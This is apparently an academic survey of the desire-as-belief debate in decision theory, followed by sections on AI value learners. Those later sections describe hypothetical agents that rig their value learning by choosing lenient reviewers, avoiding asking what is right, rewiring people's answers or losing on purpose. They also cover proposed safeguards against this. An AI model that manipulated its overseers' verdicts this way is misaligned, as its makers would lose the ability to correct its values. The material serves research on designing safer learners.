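Suppose a resident of a town doesn't know whether the council will build a bridge, or whether the bridge would be good. Let A be "the council builds the bridge". Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the proof in roughly these steps:

1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(A is good).
2. Suppose she learns A and nothing else. She updates by conditionalization, which means that her new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given A. Her credence that the bridge is good is now P(A is good | A).
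3. V(A) is the average utility of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by her credences given A. Learning A does not change those credences, and the utility of each world stays fixed, so V(A) is the same as before. Philosophers call this premise invariance.
4. The thesis applies to every rational agent, so it still applies to her after she has learned A. Therefore V(A) = P(A is good | A).
5. From steps 1 and 4, P(A is good) = P(A is good | A).

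So what the council does can never be evidence of whether the bridge is good. This is already hard to accept. Weatherson (2018) points out in *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief* that if A is a choice made by someone whose moral judgment we trust, then A and "A is good" are evidence for each other.

Even an agent who satisfies step 5 today may not satisfy it tomorrow. Suppose the resident starts with these credences:

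| | The bridge would be good | The bridge would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The council does not build it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Her credence that the bridge would be good is 1/2, both unconditionally and given that the council builds it. A cynical but reliable neighbor then tells her that the council rejects only good plans. If she learns nothing else from this remark, she learns "A or A is good", because she can rule out only the case in which the council rejects a bad bridge. The other three cases now have credence 1/3 each. The bridge would be good in two of them, so P(A is good) has risen to 2/3. The council also builds the bridge in two of the three cases, but the bridge is good in only one of those, so P(A is good | A) is still 1/2.

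The thesis now requires the bridge to have desirability 2/3. If she then learned that the council was building it, her credence that it was good would fall to 1/2, and the thesis would require its desirability to fall too. But by step 3, learning A cannot change the desirability of A, so she cannot meet both requirements.

Other news has the same effect. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) consider an agent who learns that A is not both true and good, as the resident would if the neighbor said that the council never builds anything good. Her credence that the bridge would be good would then be 1/3, but 0 given that the council builds it. The gap can be much wider. Suppose she is 99% sure that the council will reject the plan, and still thinks the bridge is equally likely to be good or bad. Hearing that the council rejects only good plans then raises her credence that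 the bridge would be good from 0.5 to about 0.99, while her credence given that the council builds it stays at 0.5. For this reason, Hájek and Pettit think in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that it would not help to weaken the thesis to require only that desirability be close to credence in goodness, or proportional to it.

Williams doubts that the proof is conclusive. It assumes that an agent could rationally end up with the credences that result from conditionalizing on "A or A is good". Perhaps nobody can learn exactly that and nothing more, since news about the facts may also affect our views about what is good. The resident, for example, would probably also learn something about the council's judgment. But a defender of the thesis who makes this objection has to say which kinds of news a rational agent can receive, and the neighbor's remark seems to be news that such an agent could receive.

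### Does learning A change how much one wants it?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 3. They give their fullest explanation in their preprint, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), using the idea of desirability as news value. Before the student with the exam chose, her prospects were worth 5.5, with studying at 7.0 and resting at 4.0. Jeffrey set this starting point to 0, which is also the desirability of any proposition that is true in every world, because such a proposition is no news. On his scale, studying is worth 1.5 and resting −1.5. Once she is certain that she will study, "I study" is no longer news either, so its desirability is now 0 and that of resting is −3.

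Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates argues that people desire only what they don't already have. It also fits how economists measure a desire, by what someone would give up to satisfy it. A person might give up a great deal to make a friend safe, but nothing if she already knows the friend is safe.

Lewis argued for invariance on the grounds that a world is specific in every relevant respect, so it includes the truth about what is good. He imagined a world in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer forever. Though sure that pain is not good, he said this world would be good, because in valuing a world "we just follow the built-in hypothesis". Changing one's mind about what is actually good would therefore not change the value of any world. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument requires worlds that include a verdict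 on their own goodness, whereas the desire-as-belief thesis requires only verdicts on ordinary facts, such as the building of a bridge.

Their objection to invariance depends on the choice of scale. On the original scale, studying is worth 7.0 both before and after the student learns that she will study, so invariance holds. The thesis seems to need a scale of this kind, since it fixes 0 as the value of what is certainly bad and 1 as the value of what is certainly good. If desirability is instead news value, and the thesis is true, then a resident who learns that the council has built the bridge must move her credence that it is good toward a neutral value, because the bridge is no longer news. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that beliefs about goodness can vary in this way, but think it harmless because the agent's ranking of worlds stays the same. But most people who wonder whether a bridge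 is good are not wondering how much better it is than they expected.

They also argue against the simple thesis without appealing to learning. Suppose two friends fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving the first would be good, so by the thesis, saving that friend has a desirability close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, so its desirability would have to be nearly 2, but no credence can be higher than 1. If six friends fell overboard and saving all six were six times as desirable as saving one, our credence that saving any particular friend would be good could be no higher than 1/6.

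"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning here, although the zero of a utility scale is usually arbitrary. If letting both friends drown has value 0, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving one if saving one for certain is as good as an even chance of saving both or neither. The argument works equally well if we calculate the value of a rescue using causal decision theory. The only way to answer it is to allow goodness to have more than two levels.

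### Expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person should desire something to the degree that she expects good from it. Let G₀, G₁ and so on be the propositions that the world is good to degree 0, 1 and so on. Then

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Suppose the resident's credences, given that the council builds the bridge, are 0.2 that the world is good to degree 0, 0.5 that it is good to degree 5, and 0.3 that it is good to degree 10. The bridge then has desirability (0.2 × 0) + (0.5 × 5) + (0.3 × 10) = 5.5. This is Jeffrey's equation with the worlds grouped by how good they are. On a fixed scale, it still holds after the resident learns the news that made Lewis's version fail, because both sides of the equation depend on the same conditional credences.

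Broome thinks both sides of the dispute about Hume can accept this. They disagree only about what ultimately makes a world good. Hume's followers say people's desires do, and their opponents deny it.

With only two levels of goodness, the corresponding equation is V(A) = P(the world is good | A). Lewis did not try to refute it. Campbell (2017) says in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis considered it unproblematic but too strong to be the view his opponents wanted. If one objective standard determines which worlds are good, any two rational people with the same beliefs must want the same things. Campbell answers that the standard could differ from person to person.

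Campbell also thinks that Lewis's proof begs the question. On his analysis, the thesis itself implies that an agent's credence in "A is good" equals her credence that something good happens given A. If so, we should not use a table in which the bridge and its goodness vary independently. Lewis could reply with his 1976 theorem that no fixed proposition has a credence that always equals a given conditional credence. Campbell grants this but notes that it would be a different argument against the thesis, and that philosophers dispute the theorem.

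Expected goodness may have difficulties too. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Expected goodness also addresses a slightly different question from the resident's. She asked whether the bridge would be good, whereas Broome's formula concerns how good the whole world would be if the council built it. Williams thinks it natural to want an account of how people are also motivated by the belief that a particular thing would be good, such as giving some money to charity.

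### Letting "good" change its meaning

Lewis's proof assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. Just as "I am hungry" expresses different propositions when different people say it, "A is good" might express a different proposition when the speaker's credences or values change.

In the bridge example, the resident's credence in the original proposition rises to 2/3 when her neighbor speaks, while the desirability of the bridge remains 1/2. The thesis would still be true if "the bridge is good" now expressed some other proposition in which her credence was 1/2. No such proposition exists with three equally likely cases, because every combination of them has credence 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Hájek and Pettit mention this kind of gap. Splitting each case in two by the toss of a fair coin would fill it, because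 some combinations of the six resulting cases have credence 1/2.

Some moral theories already imply that the meaning changes. If "This is good" means "I approve of this", then what "good" expresses depends on the speaker's attitudes. Many consequentialists define the right act as the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences, so what "right" expresses when she uses it changes with her credences.

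Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any number between 0 and 1, some proposition has that credence, but we have no reason to call it the proposition that A is objectively good. Disagreement is also a problem. If one resident says "the bridge is good", meaning that she approves of it, and another says "it isn't", meaning that he disapproves, they do not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people assume their minds work alike, so a difference in approval is a sign that somebody has made a mistake. This gives the residents a reason to keep talking, but each presumably thinks that the other has said something false about the bridge.

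Bradley and List avoid the problem by restricting the thesis. They treat each world as a complete set of facts paired with a complete set of verdicts about what is good. If an agent's credences about facts and verdicts are independent, and she learns only facts, she can satisfy both the thesis and invariance before and after learning. The remark about the council violates this restriction because it connects what the council does with what is good. So does any case in which we trust someone's judgment.

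### Hero

Weatherson gives a case of that kind in slides for a 2018 talk. Hero must choose among acts A and B and some less attractive options. We have credence 0.5 that A would be good and 0.9 that B would be. But Hero has excellent judgment about acts like A and no special judgment about acts like B. If she does A, we will be certain that it is good.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the act is good | 0.5 | 0.9 |
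| Credence that it is good, given that Hero does it | 1 | 0.9 |

These numbers are consistent. Suppose we think there is a 0.2 chance that Hero will do A. Then our credence that A is good, given that she does something else, must be 0.375, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5.

We should hope that Hero does A, because she will then certainly have done something good. It is less clear what she should do if she knows all this and wants to act well. Weatherson calls the view that people should maximize the probability of acting well "moral uncertaintism" and distinguishes two versions. On the evidential version, Hero should choose the act that is most likely to be good given that she does it, which is A. On the causal version, she should choose the act that is now most likely to be good, which is B. Weatherson (2019) compares such cases to Newcomb's problem in the abstract of a later talk, *Desire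 as Belief and Moral Newcomb Problems*.

If Hero chooses A because choosing it would be evidence that A is good, her choice may no longer be evidence. Her choices are evidence because she notices what makes acts like A good or bad. If she picks A only because picking it would be a good sign, she is no longer responding to those features, and someone with no moral judgment could have reasoned the same way. Our credence that A is good should then remain 0.5, and B is the better choice at 0.9.

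A defender of the evidential version can take this into account by including Hero's reasons in the description of the act. Her credence that the act is good is 1.0 for "Hero does A on its merits" but only 0.5 for "Hero does A as a good sign". She cannot decide at will to be moved by A's merits. If she thinks about A and finds that its merits draw her to it, she has learned that A is good before she acts, much as Coco learned of her migraine from the craving. Both versions then recommend A. If she doesn't find herself drawn to A, both recommend B. The two versions still disagree if she cannot tell what is moving her.

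Weatherson thinks the evidential version is better, but puts little weight on his own intuitions here because he rejects moral uncertaintism. He uses the case mainly to answer Lewis. Someone who accepts the evidential version holds that V(A) = P(A is good | A), and so has an independent reason to reject step 1 of the proof, which would rank B above A. Someone who accepts the causal version rejects step 3, because it calculates the value of an act from credences conditional on the act. So although Lewis's proof is valid, nobody has reason to accept all its premises.

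Williams is less confident about the causal half of this answer. An agent may be certain how everything causally depends on her choice. On one standard formulation of causal decision theory, such an agent's causal and evidential credences are the same, and a version of the proof applies to her. So anyone who claims that the thesis holds for every rational agent cannot avoid the proof just by switching to causal decision theory.

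### When facts depend on values

Hero's act is evidence about what is good, but what is good can also be evidence about how someone will act. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski describes Ulrikke, a wise friend who spends her Saturdays working for whatever cause she judges worthiest. Someone who became convinced that relieving poverty was the worthiest cause would expect to find her at the homeless shelter.

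Podgorski uses a stranger case to show that this matters for choice. An honest angel who knows what is good gives Heloise a box and tells her that something good will happen if she opens it. From the noise inside, she works out that it contains either an azzip or a buzzip, both rare creatures. She is equally confident in two moral theories. On the first, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On the second, the values are reversed. Since she trusts the angel, she is certain that the box contains an azzip if the first theory is true and a buzzip if the second is.

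She should obviously open the box. But the formula Hedden examined for averaging over moral theories uses the same factual credences under every theory. Her credence in each creature is 0.5, so opening the box is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on both theories. Leaving it closed is worth 0, so the formula ranks that option higher. It would rank the options the same way if the box came from an honest devil who had promised her something bad, because her separate credences about creatures and theories would be the same.

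The remedy is to use her credences given each theory:

Σ P(Tᵢ) × [Σ P(Oⱼ | A and Tᵢ) × Vᵢ(Oⱼ)]

Opening the angel's box is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and opening the devil's is worth −2. Jeffrey's equation would also replace P(Tᵢ) with P(Tᵢ | A). This makes no difference for Heloise, because opening the box is not evidence for either theory, but it does for Hero. If A is good on one theory and bad on the other, A is worth 0.5 by Podgorski's formula and 1 by Jeffrey's.

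Podgorski thinks Heloise's case is a problem for philosophers who hold that only doubt about the facts should affect what we do. If the first theory is true, someone who used its values and ignored moral doubt would give opening the box an expected value of −0.5, even though they knew the result would be good. Those philosophers could reply that a decent person cares about things like suffering rather than goodness as such. But then Heloise should be indifferent to the angel's promise, even though it is the most relevant thing she knows.

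### What a world has to contain

A model of an agent who is uncertain about values needs worlds that differ in value as well as in fact. In Weatherson's simplest model, each world is a set of facts paired with a number, which is 1 if those facts are good and 0 if they are bad. That number is the world's utility. The model is consistent as long as ordinary EDT with bounded utilities is, because we can convert one into the other. The ordinary credence in a set of facts is the total credence in its two worlds, and its ordinary utility is the good world's share of that total.

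However, learning about values has a strange effect in this model. Suppose Hero cares about only one factual proposition, which is either true (T) or false (F), and gives each of the four worlds a credence of 1/4. An argument then convinces her that T would be good, so she rules out the world in which T holds and is bad.

| World | Before | After conditionalizing |
|---|---|---|
| T, good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
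| T, bad | 1/4 | 0 |
| F, good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| F, bad | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The utility of T has risen from 1/2 to 1, as it should. But her credence in T has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, because ruling out "T, bad" removes half of her credence in T and none of her credence in F. If T is "it rains tomorrow", she has become less confident that it will rain because she heard a good argument that rain would help the crops.

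One response is to abandon conditionalization for moral learning. Hero could move her credence in "T, bad" to "T, good", which would then have credence 1/2, and leave her credence in F unchanged. But her distribution over these worlds then looks less like belief. Since we can build it from ordinary credences and utilities, it may be a mixture of belief and desire. Weatherson considers this a weak objection, because beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as what time it is now, don't change by conditionalization either.

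The other solution is for each world to contain a verdict on every possible set of facts, not just its own. There are four ways to assign "good" or "bad" to T and F, and each can be combined with T or with F, giving eight worlds. If these start out equally likely, learning that T would be good rules out two worlds in which T is true and two in which F is true, so Hero's credence in T stays at 1/2 and she can update by conditionalization. Bradley and List's worlds have this structure too.

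With ten possible sets of facts, the simple model has 20 worlds and the fuller one has 10,240. Weatherson is more concerned that many of the extra distinctions make no difference to behavior. Suppose two people are certain that T would be good if it held, and agree about how good F would be if it held. They disagree about whether F would have been good in the worlds where T holds. They differ in belief, but they assign the same desirability to every factual proposition and so make the same choices. This is a problem for functionalists, who hold that the role a mental state plays, including its effects on behavior, makes it the kind of state it is. Someone who agrees with Joyce that beliefs need not be reducible to preferences has less reason to object.

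So a supporter of the evidential version has to give up either conditionalization or functionalism. Weatherson calls this a puzzle rather than a refutation, since few people would insist on keeping both. A more complicated model might also preserve both.

### Obligations that conflict

Lewis's proof concerns what happens when an agent learns something. It leaves open whether her desires could, at a single moment, match her beliefs about what is good. Schwarz shows in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief* that even such a match can have an odd consequence if the beliefs are about what ought to be the case.

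Schwarz imagines Frederic, who wants nothing for its own sake except that things are as they should be. He therefore desires each proposition as much as he believes that it ought to be true:

V(A) = P(A ought to be the case)

Call a world good if it is as it ought to be, and suppose that Frederic gives good worlds utility 1 and all others 0. By Jeffrey's equation, the desirability of A is his credence that the world is good given A. Therefore

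P(A ought to be the case) = P(the world is good | A)

Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two of them good, and let A be the proposition that one particular good world is actual. If A is true, the world is certainly good, so Frederic is certain that A ought to be the case. If A is false, one of the three remaining worlds is good, so he has credence 1/3 that not-A ought to be the case. He therefore has credence 1/3 that A and not-A each ought to be the case. By the same calculation, he is certain that the other good world ought to be actual too, although only one world can be actual.

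The standard logic of obligation rules this out with an axiom that A and not-A are never both obligatory. Philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas in the strict sense reject the axiom, and they may have good reasons. But Frederic's circumstances are nothing like those of Sartre's student. Frederic has to take such dilemmas seriously only because his desires match his beliefs about what ought to be.

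Schwarz first suspects the assumption about utilities. In some worlds the norms are liberal. Everything that happens there complies with them, but they don't require any particular world to be actual. Frederic should presumably be happy to live in such a world. He could give utility 1 to every world except those that ought not to be actual, but the same argument would apply to this larger set of good worlds. He could instead use three levels, with 1 for worlds that ought to be actual, −1 for worlds that ought not to be, and 0 for the rest. Schwarz finds that this does not help either, because a world with utility −1 has a negative desirability, which no credence can match. Frederic would have to give such worlds no credence, and the original argument would apply to the others.

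The assumption to reject must then be either Jeffrey's equation or the claim that desirability equals credence in what ought to be. An evidentialist will want to keep the equation and has good reason to drop the claim. Learning A would assure Frederic that everything is as it ought to be, but so would learning that the other good world is actual. So A is a fully satisfactory outcome, but it isn't obligatory. If he instead desires A to the degree that he expects the world to be good given A, he can value A at 1 and not-A at 1/3 without believing that either is obligatory.

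## An agent that learns its utility function as it acts

People who build an artificial agent may know roughly what they want from it but be unable to write that down as a utility function. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes giving the agent many candidate utility functions, each with a probability of being the right one, and having it revise those probabilities as it acts. Researchers call such an agent a value learner. Unlike the resident who wondered about the bridge and simply heard some news, a value learner can choose which evidence about value it receives.

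### Averaging over candidate utilities

Dewey's agent takes the action with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(h | e, a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

Here e is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and h is a complete history, which continues e to the end of the agent's life. P(h | e, a) is the probability of that history if the agent now takes action a. U(h) is the value that a candidate utility function U gives to the history, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything in h. The sum in brackets averages over the candidates, and the outer sum averages over the histories. The builders have to supply P(U | h), which is the agent's rule for learning values. For example, the rule might make the agent 99% sure that murder is bad if every programmer it asks says so.

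The agent judges each future by the probabilities it would have at the end of that future. The post *Value learners and wireheading* shows why with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose the delivery is worth 10 in the right place and nothing in the wrong one, and finding out where the customer is reduces the total by 1. Delivering without checking is worth 5, and checking first is worth 9. If the drone judged the second plan by its present probabilities, a delivery to either place would be worth 5 whatever it found out. Checking first would then be worth only 4, so the drone would deliver without checking.

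Dewey contrasted this design with reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes a reward signal. According to the wiki entry *Value learning*, Dewey objected that such an agent may pursue rewards that diverge from what its builders value. Suppose the customer presses a button when the sandwich arrives. A drone that maximizes button presses would do best to press the button itself. A value learner treats a press only as evidence that the delivery was right, and a sensible learning rule would not count the drone's own presses as evidence.

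The sum in brackets depends only on h, so it is a utility function on complete histories, like those Wyeth and Hutter study. *Value learners and wireheading* concludes that an agent that changes its utility function in this way is equivalent to one with a fixed utility function. Whether that function is good depends on the learning rule.

### A lenient reviewer and a strict one

A badly chosen rule gives the agent a reason to manipulate what it learns. Suppose it has finished a piece of work that is worth 10 by a lax standard and 2 by a severe one. It must send the work to one of two reviewers, who will say which standard is right, and its rule is to believe whatever the reviewer says. The lenient reviewer names the lax standard 90% of the time, and the strict reviewer names it 30% of the time. The agent's belief in the lax standard will therefore average 0.9 after the first reviewer and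 0.3 after the second:

V(lenient) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

V(strict) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4

The agent will choose the lenient reviewer, and would give up as much as 4.8 units of value to avoid the strict one, although the work is the same in both cases. A CDT agent would make the same choice, because the choice of reviewer helps cause the verdict, and under this rule the verdict determines which standard is right.

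An agent with such a rule may also refuse to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, borrows an example from a comedy sketch. An agent is evenly divided between a utility function that gives 1 for each cake it bakes and another that gives 1 for each death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It knows that its programmer, if asked, would say that cake is right. If it asks, it will bake one cake, which will be worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain evenly divided and cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask.

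*Value learners and wireheading* offers a test for faults of this kind, in which the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it would have positive expected utility for the agent, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only task is to pick out pictures of the number 9.

### When the hazard disappears

Now suppose that one of the standards is right whatever the reviewers say, and that the agent treats a verdict as evidence about which one it is. Let L be the proposition that the lax standard is right, a the choice of reviewer and v the verdict. After the verdict, the agent's credence in L is P(L | v, a). Before the verdict, the agent can calculate the average of that future credence:

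Σ P(v | a) × P(L | v, a) = Σ P(L and v | a) = P(L | a)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because the reviewer gives exactly one verdict. If the choice of reviewer gives no evidence about the standard, P(L | a) equals P(L), so the agent's average belief after the verdict equals its belief before it. With a prior of 0.5, both choices are worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

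The reviewers can still differ as much as they did before. In this example the agent knows their habits and discounts their verdicts accordingly:

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the lax standard if it is right | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Chance of naming the lax standard if it is wrong | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Overall chance of naming the lax standard | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Credence in the lax standard if the reviewer names it | 0.54 | 0.83 |
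| Credence in the lax standard if the reviewer names the severe one | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Average credence afterward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent may still prefer one reviewer, but only because a verdict can help it decide what to do next. Suppose it can revise the work after the verdict, and the revised work would be worth 7 by either standard. After the lenient reviewer it will always revise, because even a favorable verdict makes the unrevised work worth only about 6.4, so choosing that reviewer is worth 7. After the strict reviewer it will leave the work alone if the verdict is "lax", because the work is then worth about 8.7, and revise it otherwise. Choosing the strict reviewer is worth 0.3 × 8.67 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.5, so the agent now prefers the strict reviewer, which it was previously trying to avoid.

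Armstrong calls the equality between present belief and average future belief "conservation of expected ethics", and shows that it is not enough when values are mixed with facts. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing, cakes or deaths, and only one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easy, but will find out before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will make three of the easy thing, which is worth 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the hard option is right. It will then make one of the right thing, which is worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet its average belief in each utility function is 0.5 either way, because it considers each option equally likely to be the hard one.

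The equality therefore has to hold given any fact. Given that causing deaths is easy, the agent must already be certain that causing them is wrong, whether or not it asks. It would then choose the hard option anyway, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

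The same paper therefore describes an agent that is simply compensated when its values change. When it switches from utility function u to v, its total becomes

v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it does not switch)

Suppose an agent that uses the lax standard expects to score 10, and would expect to score 2 if a reviewer switched it to the severe one. After the switch, its total is its score by the severe standard, minus 2, plus 10. It expects 10 with or without the switch, so it has no reason to seek or avoid either reviewer. But this correction also makes the agent oddly shortsighted, since it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain by its present standard.

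### Riggable and influenceable learning

A learner can also interfere with its teachers without changing its average belief. In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong (2016) imagines an agent that learns its values from people's answers. The agent might build a robot that rewires people to answer one way or the other at random, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to give the opposite ones. In either case, if both answers were equally likely before the rewiring, they remain equally likely after it.

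*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that separate such cases. In its example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which career to value and accepts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

A learning process is riggable if the average of the reward functions that the agent expects to end up with depends on its policy. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, meaning the way the world would respond to each thing the agent might do. Writing R for a reward function and μ for an environment, the agent's beliefs after any complete history h must then satisfy

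P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A reader of *Cake, or death!*, an earlier post on the same problem, had already suggested that a possible world should specify what would happen under each of the agent's strategies. The programmer's answer is then part of the world even if the agent never asks for it.

Whether the child's learning meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents:

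| The child's belief | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | No | Yes |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |

With the first belief, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. With the second, each career has a probability of 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will become certain of whichever career the chosen parent names, even though no fact about the world makes either one right. With the third belief, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled.

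Influence over which utility function an agent learns can matter even when the agent can't change the average of the functions it might learn. In a chess example, a coin toss determines whether the agent plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its own side to lose. Each goal still has a probability of 1/2, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

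Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by essentially the same calculation as for the reviewers. They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same averages, and so the same best policies, provided it can use a large enough set of environments. The converse offers limited reassurance because the new process may need strange reward functions. For the child with the second belief, the right function when both parents would say "banker" could be 1.5 times the banker's function minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

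An agent with a riggable process may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1, although asking her is the worse choice by either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never makes such a choice. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

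Their remedy is to define the right reward function by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. In their example, an agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. It cannot affect the answer if it is told to maximize the one that someone put there an hour ago, or the one that someone would have put there if nobody had switched the agent on.

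They tested the idea in a small grid world, where the agent can collect money or a stethoscope and loses 0.1 for each move. The father is close by and the mother is further away. The default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The agents learned by trial and error in 1,000 runs, with these results:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
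|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says: 2.45 | Asks the mother and does as she says: 5.0 |

In the second case, the ordinary agent values its policy at 4.9 because it stays evenly divided between the two careers as long as it asks nobody. The third result depends on the choice of default. If the father had been the default, his answer would have been correct. With this remedy, the builders therefore still have to decide whose answer should count, and define "asking" and "parent" well enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the builders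 have to get these definitions right in advance.

### When the choice is itself evidence

The proof about the reviewers requires that P(L | a) equals P(L), and under EDT this can fail even if the agent's actions don't affect the standard. Suppose the agent's makers sealed the right standard in an envelope yesterday. Makers with lax standards tend to produce agents that choose lenient reviewers, so the agent's choice is evidence about its makers and therefore about the standard. Suppose the agent's credence in the lax standard is 0.9 given that it chooses the lenient reviewer and 0.3 given that it chooses the strict one. If it has credence 1/3 that it will choose the lenient reviewer, its overall credence in the lax standard is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5.

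An evidential agent values the choices at 9.2 and 4.4, as it did when the reviewers determined the standard. A causal agent values both at 6. The evidential agent is not learning badly. For each choice, its average credence after the verdict equals its credence given that choice, so the difference between the choices exists before any reviewer speaks.

This agent will also accept a certain loss. If the lenient reviewer charges a fee worth 1 by both standards, choosing that reviewer is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, which is still more than 4.4. Yet whichever standard is in the envelope, the agent would have scored 1 more with the strict reviewer. The theorem of Armstrong and colleagues seems to rule this out, since the learning process is uninfluenceable. But in their model an agent's choice of policy is never evidence about its environment. An evidential agent replaces P(μ) with P(μ | π),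 where π is its policy, and the average

Σ P(μ | π) × P(R | μ)

can then vary with the policy even though the right reward function depends only on the environment. The counterfactual remedy does not help, because what the makers would have written if they had never switched the agent on may be correlated with its choice too.

This is Newcomb's problem with a standard instead of money in the opaque box, and both sides can repeat their arguments. Weatherson's Hero had a better reason to treat her choice as evidence, since it reflected good judgment about the act, whereas this agent's choice reflects only where it came from. The two sides no longer disagree if the agent can detect its own leaning toward lenient reviewers before it chooses, as Coco detected her craving.

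Armstrong's condition, conservation of expected ethics, can be read causally or evidentially. The 2015 paper uses the probability of a world given that the agent "would choose action a", and sets aside in a footnote how to define such counterfactuals. The agent with the sealed envelope satisfies the condition on the causal reading but violates it on the evidential one. In a closely related point about learning facts, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) argues in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that both EDT and the usual form of CDT may forbid gathering free evidence when doing so is itself a sign of something it does not cause.

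Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's 2016 post, identified conservation of expected ethics with Desire Reflection, a principle from Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007). Under this principle, a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Arntzenius argues that EDT violates it and CDT does not. If Carey is right, the gap is an instance of a known objection to EDT.

However, Schwarz's *Desire Reflection* argues that violating one version of the principle can be rational. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. Buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should buy. Later, after forgetting whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope she didn't buy one, because she would then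 have an extra dollar. She could foresee this when she made her choice, but it gave her no reason not to buy.

Carey's comparison is also loose. Conservation of expected ethics concerns credences about which utility function is right, while Desire Reflection concerns how desirable an act is. The agent with the envelope is troubling because it pays a fee for a sign of a lax standard, whereas Mary's dollar actually improves her chances.

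### Agents unsure of their goals

Both the reviewer proof and the counterfactual remedy require a correct standard that stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI system does. The same event can then be good according to a person's earlier preferences and bad according to their later ones. The paper compares eight ways of defining what the system should aim for and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

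Much recent work instead assumes a fixed goal that a person has in mind. In an assistance game, a human and a robot act together to achieve a goal that only the human knows. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) updates its beliefs about the goal by Bayes' rule each time the human acts. In one example, the two use blocks to build a shape that the human has in mind and that the robot's moves cannot change. The human's first moves are evidence of which shape it is. The human can work out what the robot believes, and so can choose moves partly to teach it the goal.

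*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that these games assume the human has a utility function and leave the robot uncertain only about which one. If Sartre's student has no common scale for comparing his mother and his country, a robot that grows more confident about his utility function is mistaken, because he doesn't have one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) partly answers the objection. Its learner estimates several utility functions at once from a person's choices, and a complete ranking is the special case in which one function is enough. This would work for a student with two utility functions, but not for one whose preferences are still unformed.

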